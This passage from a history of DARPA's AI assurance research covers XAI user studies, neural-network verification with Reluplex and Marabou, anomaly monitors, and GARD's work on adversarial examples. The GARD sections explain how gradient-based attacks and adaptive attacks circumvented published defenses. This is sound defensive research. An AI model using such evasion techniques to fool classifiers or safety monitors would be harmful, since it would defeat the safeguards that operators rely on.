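About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)* by Matt Turek, who took over from Gunning as program manager in 2019. Researchers guided 1,900 of the participants in person or by video, and the other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, some on Mechanical Turk.

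Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the system was wrong, especially in unusual cases. Reading an explanation also took mental effort, which could make people perform worse. These findings are plausible, but Turek's slides gave no effect sizes. The participants were also spread over many experiments with different systems and tasks, so the total number of participants is a good measure of how much testing DARPA paid for, but not of how well explanations worked.

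In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019) tested a system built by the company Charles River Analytics that detected pedestrians in images and explained its decisions with a short narrative about causes. The 22 participants trusted the system more and were more willing to accept it when they had the explanations, but they were no better at predicting what it would do.

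This result was awkward for a program meant to help users know when to trust a machine, because people who trust a system more without understanding it better may accept more of its mistakes. Still, 22 participants are too few to rule out a modest improvement in understanding, and Tittle and colleagues thought they needed better ways to measure it.

A study with radiologists was more encouraging. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained its diagnoses by showing similar examples. Turek reported that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's diagnosis better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had apparently learned something about the algorithm itself, including where it was wrong. Carnegie Mellon University tested an interactive tool for finding trojans in models from IARPA's TrojAI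 program. By Turek's account, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020 did alone.

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a longer series of DARPA-funded experiments at Oregon State University. In the first experiment, 124 people watched an AI play a simple game in which it controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations, another saw maps of what influenced the AI's decisions, a third saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. Everyone tried to predict 14 of the AI's decisions and, at the end of the two-hour session, described how it worked.

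Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than those who saw none. In every group, the accuracy of predictions varied widely from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved with practice.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that the problem lay partly in the AI, which chose actions without predicting how the game would develop and so might have had no coherent plan for anyone to understand. They built another AI that looked several moves ahead in a version of StarCraft II, and showed people the futures it had considered. In a study with 22 students, the 11 who could see these futures made 48 comments about the AI's reasoning that used the explanations. The other 11, who saw explanations of an AI that did not look ahead, made 20 such comments.

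The researchers also noticed that people had to work out for themselves how to use an explanation. They adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army has used since the 1970s, in which soldiers compare what was supposed to happen with what did happen. Users first wrote down what they thought the AI should do next. They then watched the game, described what had happened and why, and suggested changes. Participants in early trials by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues said the procedure helped them organize their thoughts.

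*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reported a later, larger comparison in full. Participants, who all knew this type of game, looked for flaws in the AI's reasoning. They all had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who followed it filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

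Everyone in this experiment had the explanations, so it shows the value of the procedure but not how much the explanations added. A careful user who followed the same steps without the explanations might also have found more flaws. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a form of education. A user has to work with an explanation to learn from it, as a student has to do exercises.

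### Do explanations make people trust AI?

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies with usable statistics, drawn from 1,305 search results for 2017 to 2024. It found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

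The relationship between explainability and trust is fairly weak, although Atf and Lewis call it moderate. Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so differences in explainability account for about 4 percent of the differences in trust. The studies also covered models from simple decision trees to deep networks, and the effect may be much larger in some settings than in others. The correlation doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust.

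Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. A higher score may be good for a company that wants customers to accept its product, but the intelligence analyst in DARPA's example benefits only if the software deserves the extra trust. The average correlation does not show whether it does.

### What failed, according to the program's managers

Gunning and colleagues acknowledged several changes of plan in their retrospective. The biggest was that DARPA dropped the common test problems planned for all the teams in the second phase, because it thought it would learn more from a variety of problems. This gave the teams more freedom, but nobody could then say which of the eleven approaches worked best. GARD and TrojAI, which started later, did use shared tests.

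The teams designed and ran their own user studies. The Naval Research Laboratory scored the quality of the designs on criteria including the choice of task, participants, hypotheses and analysis. This was a useful safeguard against bad experiments, but weaker than TrojAI's independent testing.

The psychology team also fell short of DARPA's original goal, a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be. The program's managers conceded that this was too ambitious. The team did produce descriptive models of how explanations affect users, which helped the other teams design their studies. The program ended without standard measures of whether an explanation works, although it had planned to define them in the first phase. Gunning and colleagues doubted that one kind of explanation would ever suit everyone. For example, a doctor explains a diagnosis differently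 to a patient, a colleague and a review board.

DARPA had assumed that the most accurate systems were usually the hardest to explain, but the program's researchers found cases in which work on explanation made a system more accurate. One technique from Berkeley's team checked whether a network was using the right part of a picture and used the result to correct the network's answer. Turek reported that accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent in identifying birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent in identifying aircraft. The technique did not require anyone to read an explanation, so these gains do not show whether explanations help users.

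In the retrospective, Gunning and colleagues also recalled the fears that had motivated private donors. They wrote that the press of 2015 was full of speculation about superintelligence and an AI apocalypse, and that everyone wanted to know how to understand AI systems. By 2021, they regarded the apocalypse as a distant curiosity. DARPA planned the program amid these fears, but its managers did not present preventing a catastrophe as their goal.

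### Persuasive but unfaithful explanations

An explanation can look right without reflecting what a network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a study of methods that produce maps highlighting the important pixels in a picture. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned and should have drastically changed any faithful map. The maps from some methods, including Grad-CAM, did change, but guided backpropagation kept producing much the same map. It was mostly tracing the outlines of objects, which a simple program can do without training. A person who saw the outline of a bird in such a map could easily conclude that the network had recognized the bird.

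Adebayo and colleagues did not test RISE, which is less exposed to this problem because its maps depend entirely on the network's scores. If random weights changed the scores, the map would change too. But RISE has a related weakness, because a half-hidden photograph looks unlike anything in the training data. The score may be low because the picture is strange, not because the sheep is missing. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that altered pictures could mislead a network, which may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon.

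DARPA addressed the problem of unfaithful explanations by testing explanations on users. If people can predict a system's mistakes better after reading its explanations, the explanations must contain some truth about the system. Measures of trust or satisfaction alone do not show this, and improved performance on a task is not conclusive. For example, a saliency map might highlight a truck that an analyst had overlooked, although the network based its answer on the road. The analyst would make a better decision but learn something false about the network, which might mislead her when the next truck is parked in a field. User studies and tests of faithfulness are therefore both necessary.

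### Replacing the black box

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposed relying on explanations of black-box models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if it were always right, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90 percent of cases misleads people in the other 10 percent, and they may not know which cases those are.

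Rudin also disputed that a model people can read has to be less accurate. She reproduced DARPA's "notional" chart of accuracy against explainability and objected that it was not based on real data. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A few rules about age and criminal record predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, and a defendant could check whether a court had applied them correctly.

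The program was partly compatible with Rudin's view, because interpretable models were one of its three strategies. The University of Texas at Dallas, for example, worked on models that combine probability with readable logic. The main disagreement is about how often such models can replace a neural network. Rudin's case is strongest for data like criminal records, where each column already means something to a person. Photographs are harder, because a single pixel means almost nothing and somebody has to find useful features before writing any rules. Rudin thought that readable models were possible for images too, but in 2017 DARPA had good reason not to rely on them alone.

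The person who needs an explanation also can't always replace the model. An analyst whose agency has bought a system may have no access to its training data and no authority to demand a different model. She can still run RISE, which needs only the system's inputs and scores. Rudin would answer that the agency should have insisted on a readable model before signing the contract, which is hard to dispute when the decisions affect a person's liberty.

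## Assured Autonomy and proofs about learned controllers, from 2017

DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in 2017, the same year as XAI. XAI's researchers wanted people to understand learned systems, while engineers in Assured Autonomy wanted evidence that a learned system was safe, whether or not anyone understood it.

The main obstacle was certification. Under civil aviation rules, engineers must completely specify what a component should do and verify that it does so before it flies. Nobody can write down the right output for every image that a neural network might receive from a camera. If the network keeps learning in service, it also changes after regulators have approved it. Collins Aerospace, which joined the program with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, called such rules a serious barrier to autonomous aircraft, including military ones.

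DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes the program's goal as "continual assurance". Engineers would provisionally establish during design that a system was safe and worked correctly, then keep monitoring and re-evaluating this in operation as the system and its environment changed. DARPA applied the idea to any vehicle or machine with a "learning-enabled component", a definition broad enough to include a classifier trained once in the ordinary way.

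Three organizations supplied vehicles and led the evaluations. Boeing worked on a taxiing aircraft with Collins Aerospace, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT. The US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center worked on an off-road vehicle with HRL Laboratories, and Northrop Grumman worked on an underwater vehicle with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania. The research institute SRI also took part, and SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* puts its funding at $2.02 million. The three evaluators worked alongside the researchers, so they were less independent than TrojAI's testers.

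### Bounds and cases

Many of the networks that researchers try to verify consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the common type that replaces a negative sum with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Take a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation is to work out the range of each number in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs at most 1, and y is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 1.5.

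The true maximum is 1. The first unit outputs 1 only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second only if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, so they can never both output 1. The simple method misses this because it treats the two differences as unrelated numbers.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁. In both cases, y is at most 1. But every additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponentially long in the worst case.

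### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues at Stanford devised Reluplex to avoid most of these splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear equations and inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. It lets some of the numbers in the network be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them one at a time.

In the tiny network, a search for an input with y = 0.5 would go roughly as follows. All the numbers start at zero. The algorithm raises y to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to 0.5 so that the addition is correct. It then raises that unit's sum to match its output, which requires x₁ to be 0.5. The second unit's sum is now −0.5, and its output is still zero. All the values are now consistent, so the algorithm has found an input without splitting.

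If the target is y = 1.5, no series of repairs can succeed. The researchers' program split on a unit after repairing it five times. In this network, both cases lead to contradictions, which proves that no input produces y = 1.5. A split can also settle other units, since making the first unit's sum positive forces the second unit's output to zero. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units often settled all the others.

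The verification tool Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that it was too large for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 hidden units, all ReLUs, while earlier specialized verification tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. The networks took five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

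| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3 hours |
| Keep the score for "clear of conflict" on the good side of a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
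| Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | — |
| Advise only "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn when the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Previous certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but only the proofs could rule out a fault between the tested situations. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and the engineers had written a property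 too strict to allow this.

ACAS Xu was an unusually convenient test. The networks were small, every input had a physical meaning, and the engineers had a table to compare the answers with, none of which is true of a network that steers by camera.

### What DARPA paid for

Reluplex was not a result of Assured Autonomy, since the paper appeared in February 2017, before the program started. It acknowledges a grant from Intel. DARPA helped pay for its successor, Marabou, which Katz, Barrett and others published in 2019, but *Marabou* lists ten other funders, including the National Science Foundation, the Federal Aviation Administration and Ford.

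The researchers wrote Marabou from scratch and later extended it well beyond ReLUs. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) compares the new version with an early one on 745 problems and reports that the new one was at least ten times as fast on 263 of them. The paper does not list DARPA among its funders, so DARPA's support covered a middle stage of research that began without it and continued afterwards.

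Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so it could in principle produce a false proof. Marabou 2.0 also addresses this problem. It can write out a certificate for a separate program to check, and did so for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems.

Researchers have also used Marabou on other kinds of systems. In one case, they checked whether users of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers, could get a job done earlier by misstating the resources it needed. For most of the job profiles they examined, they proved that this would not work, but for some they found that it would.

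### Monitoring unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can't prove that a neural network will handle every camera image it might receive, so they also need to detect images unlike anything in its training data. Researchers at Vanderbilt University did this with conformal anomaly detection, which compares each new input with a set of normal examples. Koutsoukos describes several versions in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. In one, a second network compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction should be accurate for the kinds of images that network was trained on and poor for others, so the reconstruction error is used to score how unusual an image is.

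The engineers first calculate this score for a calibration set, which consists of normal images that they did not use for training. For a new image with score α, the p-value is

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ α) / (number of calibration scores).

If there are 99 calibration scores and one of them is at least as high as the new image's score, p is 1/99, or about 0.01. A common variant adds the new image to both counts, which gives (1 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.02. The variant is easier to justify. If the new image is as normal as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 2 percent chance of being one of the two highest.

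This reasoning requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same 100 images would have been equally likely. Video frames are not exchangeable, because each closely resembles the one before. Koutsoukos assumes that they are approximately exchangeable over a short window, in which most of the difference between frames is random noise.

A single low p-value is weak evidence. With 20 images a second and an alarm at 0.02, normal driving would set off a false alarm every two and a half seconds on average. The monitor therefore combines several p-values by multiplying factors of the form

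ε × p^(ε − 1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, 0.25 contributes 1, and 0.81 contributes about 0.56. The factors average 1 for normal, independent inputs, but three p-values of 0.01 in a row give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The monitor averages the product over all values of ε and raises an alarm if the result is large.

Vanderbilt tested a version of the monitor on airport images from Boeing. The researchers trained it on 23,403 images and calibrated it on 5,841, all showing airplanes or ground vehicles. They then gave it 3,249 new images of these familiar objects and 1,135 images of people, which it was supposed to flag as unfamiliar. The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) was about 0.85, so a random image of a person had about an 85 percent chance of getting a higher strangeness score than a random image of a familiar object. That is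 well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but an airport relying on the monitor alone would have to accept many false alarms or miss some of the people.

### A taxiing aircraft

An alarm helps only if something safe can take over. A run-time assurance system monitors the main controller and intervenes when necessary, for example by switching to a simpler controller that engineers can verify. Auto GCAS, which uses no machine learning, already takes control from pilots who are about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) described run-time assurance as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers until engineers could prove enough about neural networks.

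Boeing and its partners tried this approach on the ground, using a simulator and a small test aircraft that had to follow the centerline of a runway and avoid obstacles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that in the live exercise, the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. Collins Aerospace also simulated a defect in the learned component, and its monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

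The demonstration showed that the parts could work together on a real aircraft. DARPA's account does not give the number of runs, false alarms or missed obstacles, so readers cannot tell how reliable the parts were. Neema said the technology needed important further work before anyone could deploy it.

Researchers later moved from taxiing to flight. A 2022 paper by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and others, cited in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance. In 2023, Cofer and two co-authors published a paper on verifying such a network with Marabou.

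### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote such arguments for conventional machines long before the program. AI safety researchers have since adopted the format for advanced AI and usually call it a safety case.

For the taxiing aircraft, the main claim might be that it never leaves the runway. Three other claims could support this: the network estimates the aircraft's position to within a meter when the camera image is normal, as shown by tests and proofs; the monitor detects abnormal images within a second; and the brakes can then stop the aircraft before it reaches the edge. If any of these is false, the main claim no longer follows. An engineer reading the case could see that an ROC-AUC of 0.85 is poor support for the claim about the monitor.

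A conventional assurance case need not change unless the machine or its use does. Assured Autonomy's researchers wanted cases that also used evidence collected while the machine was in service. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) proposed a "dynamic assurance case", in which software keeps calculating how confident engineers can be that a stated property still holds. The researchers applied their method to an aviation platform with a neural network, but said they still had to provide assurance for the method itself. If the software overestimates how confident engineers can be, the case will look stronger than it should.

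Collins Aerospace and its partners worked on assurance cases that a computer could check for gaps. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes tools for building the assurance argument alongside the network. A computer can check that every claim has supporting evidence, but people still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credited the program with advancing both formal methods and run-time monitoring. They thought researchers still needed to work out how these methods fit into the ordinary process of designing, buying and maintaining a system. Wigness worked for the Army Research Laboratory, so this assessment came partly from the kind of organization that was supposed to use the results.

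### How far verification had come by 2026

Vanderbilt's team had hoped to verify networks like VGG-16, an image classifier far larger than the ACAS Xu networks, in less than an hour. By 2025, a VGG network was among the test problems at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held annually since 2020. Research groups enter tools that try to prove or disprove properties of networks within a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool does better to give no answer than to guess.

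Marabou came second in 2023 but is not among the seven tools ranked in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN, developed by a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, as the winner. Vanderbilt's tool, NNV, came fifth.

α,β-CROWN gets better bounds by keeping track of formulas as well as ranges. In the tiny network, for example, each ReLU receives a sum z between −1 and 1, and for all such sums ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1) / 2. Therefore

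y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1) / 2 = 1.

The inputs cancel out, leaving the exact maximum without any splitting. In larger networks the formulas are usually less precise and the tool still has to split, but it can calculate bounds quickly on graphics processors.

The tool can also analyze transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, but it may not be able to prove anything useful about a model with billions of weights. Kaulen and colleagues wrote that neural network verification "remains an open problem". For larger networks, Vanderbilt's tool offers a method based on conformal prediction that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited teams to a seventh competition in July 2026.

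### What a proof leaves out

Faster tools do not help if engineers cannot state what they want to prove. An inequality can express that another aircraft is less than a mile away, but nobody knows how to write one that holds for exactly the images that contain a person. Researchers often prove instead that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer. This avoids defining a person, but if the network missed the person in the original image, the proof only guarantees that it will also miss them in the slightly changed versions.

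One way around this is to describe the images with a second network. Wu and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained such a network to generate realistic changes in the weather, then used Marabou to check whether a classifier gave the same answer throughout. The proof covers only weather that the second network can generate, so the classifier may still fail in freezing fog if that network cannot generate it.

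The environment can also differ from the engineers' model of it. Even if ACAS Xu always gives the intended advice, two aircraft may collide because one turns more slowly than expected. Katz and colleagues had proved properties of the advice but had left to future work the question of whether following it would prevent collisions. To answer that question, engineers have to analyze the network together with the aircraft's movements, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. HRL Laboratories' software for the Army vehicle included a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle deviated from the mathematical model, so engineers could tell when their proofs might no longer apply.

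Researchers have made some progress on analyzing a network and its surroundings together. One group connected several copies of a robot's controller in Marabou, one for each time step, and searched for situations the robot would keep returning to. Marabou found such loops where other methods found none, and researchers later saw them in the real world. A separate annual competition now covers vehicles and other machines controlled by neural networks. Sasaki (2026) distinguishes it from the main verification competition, which tests networks on their own.

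## GARD and defenses against deceptive inputs, 2019–2024

Assured Autonomy was mostly about conditions that engineers had failed to foresee, while GARD, which DARPA opened to proposals in February 2019, was about opponents who create bad conditions on purpose. By then, researchers had spent about five years trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, but other researchers kept breaking the defenses they published.

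In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of the nine worked by obscuring the network's gradient, and the researchers circumvented all seven.

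The gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how much the network's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. Most attacks use it to decide how to change the picture. If a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the picture to the network, pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. A tiny change then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which changes would help. But the network itself is still as easy to fool, and raising the pixel to 0.56 still changes its input to 0.6. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient and then test the resulting picture on the complete system.

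### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted theory as well as defenses, because it thought existing defenses were reactions to particular attacks. The theory teams were to find out what makes a network vulnerable and how much protection a given amount of computing could provide. The defense teams had to protect systems that process still images and either sound or video, using image collections on the scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures. Attackers might know everything about a system, only be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs, or know almost nothing. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world.

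DARPA excluded military datasets and methods that only detected attacks. It also told the teams not to invent their own attacks. The testers would use published attacks and add new ones as they appeared.

Besides the share of lost accuracy that a defense wins back, DARPA planned to compare each defense with an existing one. If B is the model's accuracy under attack with the existing defense, the second score is

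(M − P) / (B − P).

The final target was a score above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. A defense can hardly do better than restore all the lost accuracy, so a team could exceed 100 only if the existing defense had restored less than 1 percent of it. DARPA apparently expected existing defenses to be almost useless for sound and video.

Bruce Draper, a computer vision professor at Colorado State University, took over from Siegelmann shortly before the research started. In a 2023 interview, the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, he said GARD had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defenses, while most of the work on testing tools went to companies such as IBM and Two Six Technologies and to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government.

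Intel led a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology under a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract. The team worked on object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, and tried to make them check whether their detections were coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, a detector should not label a sign as a stop sign in one frame of a video and as a speed limit sign in the next.

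### Training on the worst case

When GARD began, the most successful defense was adversarial training, which Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had put into its standard form in 2017. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the pictures it is given. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make:

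min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here, x is an image, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. The attacker adds a change δ of size at most ε to the image, and L measures the network's error. The inner maximum is the largest error the attacker can cause, E averages it over the training images, and the outer minimization is over the weights, to make this average as small as possible.

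In a simple example, a single unit has weights of 2 and −3 and inputs of 0.8 and 0.1, so its weighted sum is 1.3. A positive sum means "stop sign", and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.3. The most damaging change lowers the first input to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.4, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2, and the unit misses the sign. Adversarial training calculates the error at this altered input and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Weights of 2 and −1 would solve the problem, because the sum would be 1.5 for the original picture and 0.6 for the altered one.

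In a network with many layers, nobody can read off the worst change like this, so the computer searches for it with projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases the error. Proj then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Each step takes about as much computing as an ordinary adjustment of the weights, so a ten-step search multiplies the computing needed for training by about eleven.

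DARPA considered the method promising because it was meant to work against any attack that made small changes of the chosen kind, however the attacker found them. But it was slow, and attacks that used other kinds of change still succeeded. Training a network to withstand faint changes to every pixel does not prepare it for a bright sticker that covers only a few. The method also does not prove that a network will withstand the chosen kind of change, because the search used in training may have missed the most damaging picture.

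### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing does come with a proof. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published its best-known form in 2019. The computer makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change smaller than the radius

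R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90 percent of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network answers "stop sign" for 90 percent of the noisy copies and "speed limit sign" for the other 10 percent. Then

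R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The formula works because an attacker who moves the picture by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by the same distance. In the worst case, this lowers the leading answer by r/σ standard deviations and raises the runner-up by the same amount. If r is 0.3, "stop sign" drops to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75 percent, and is still the top answer. If r is 0.64, both answers could be at 50 percent, so the guarantee no longer holds.

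The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 could change all of them by about 0.012, or 3 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows a change of less than half a step to every number. Turning a black square of 10 by 10 pixels white is a change of about 17, some 27 times the radius. The guarantee therefore covers very faint changes but not realistic stickers.

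The guarantee also covers only this picture and only the combined system's answer. Like other proofs about small changes to a picture, it holds even if the original answer is wrong. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the computer estimates the probabilities from a sample. More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius. If σ rises to 1 but the network then recognizes the sign in only 70 percent of the copies and picks the runner-up in 30 percent, the radius shrinks to about 0.52.

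*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites attacks on certified defenses, including the Shadow Attack. Apart from sampling errors, an attack can beat a valid certificate only by making a change that the certificate does not cover, so such attacks do not refute the proof behind it.

Both methods are older than GARD's research, so the program paid for later work. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) credits GARD alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) credits GARD and the National Science Foundation. It studies what robustness guarantees are possible for models that describe each input with a few learned features. GARD also funded *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) through an agreement titled "Provably Robust Deep Learning".

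GARD was one of several funders of *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022), which is about cases where resisting an attacker conflicts with coping with ordinary changes in the data. Such cases weaken the argument that research on attacks also helps prepare models for natural conditions such as dirt and rain.

### Thirteen defenses that failed

Athalye and colleagues advised testing every new defense against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Most researchers took the advice. Almost none of the defenses published by 2017 had been tested this way, about a third had by 2018, and nearly all had by 2020.

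In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defenses that had recently appeared at the three main machine-learning conferences. In most cases, the defended network was no more accurate under attack than an undefended one. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of every defense before publishing, and all agreed that the attacks worked except for one group that did not reply.

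One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, replaced the usual ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the picture can alter which values are largest, so the network's scores jump and the gradient becomes useless, as the inventors intended. But an attacker can still try many small random changes, record the scores, and work out from the average which direction of change generally makes the network perform worse.

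Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack designed for a different defense. Tramèr and colleagues built stronger attacks entirely from known techniques, and these were always simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. They found no single attack that worked on every defense, and concluded that designing attacks could not be automated. A person has to study each defense, guess where it is weak, and try again if the guess is wrong.

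A network's measured robustness also depends on how researchers combine the results of different attacks. Suppose one attack fools a network on 50 of 100 pictures and a second attack fools it on the other 50. Reported separately, each attack leaves the network with an accuracy of 50 percent, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on every picture. Athalye and colleagues recommended counting a picture as safe only if every attack on it fails.

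Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so their result does not show that every published defense would fail. But they reported on every defense they had selected, and they allowed that some of the techniques might still improve robustness, although their inventors had not shown that they did.

### Armory, the Toolbox and APRICOT

Known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defenses, so these results don't show that the rule against inventing attacks was a mistake. GARD needed people who would adapt those techniques to each new defense, and tools that made this easier.

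GARD's main tool was Armory, a testbed that Two Six Technologies developed. A tester chooses a model, an attack and a defense, and Armory runs the model on normal inputs, on attacked inputs, and on attacked inputs with the defense in place. Its attacks and defenses come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, so a tester can swap one attack or defense for another without rewriting the experiment. IBM had started the Toolbox outside GARD, and the program paid for improvements. Draper saw the Toolbox as a tool for people who build AI systems, and Armory as one for people who test systems that others have built.

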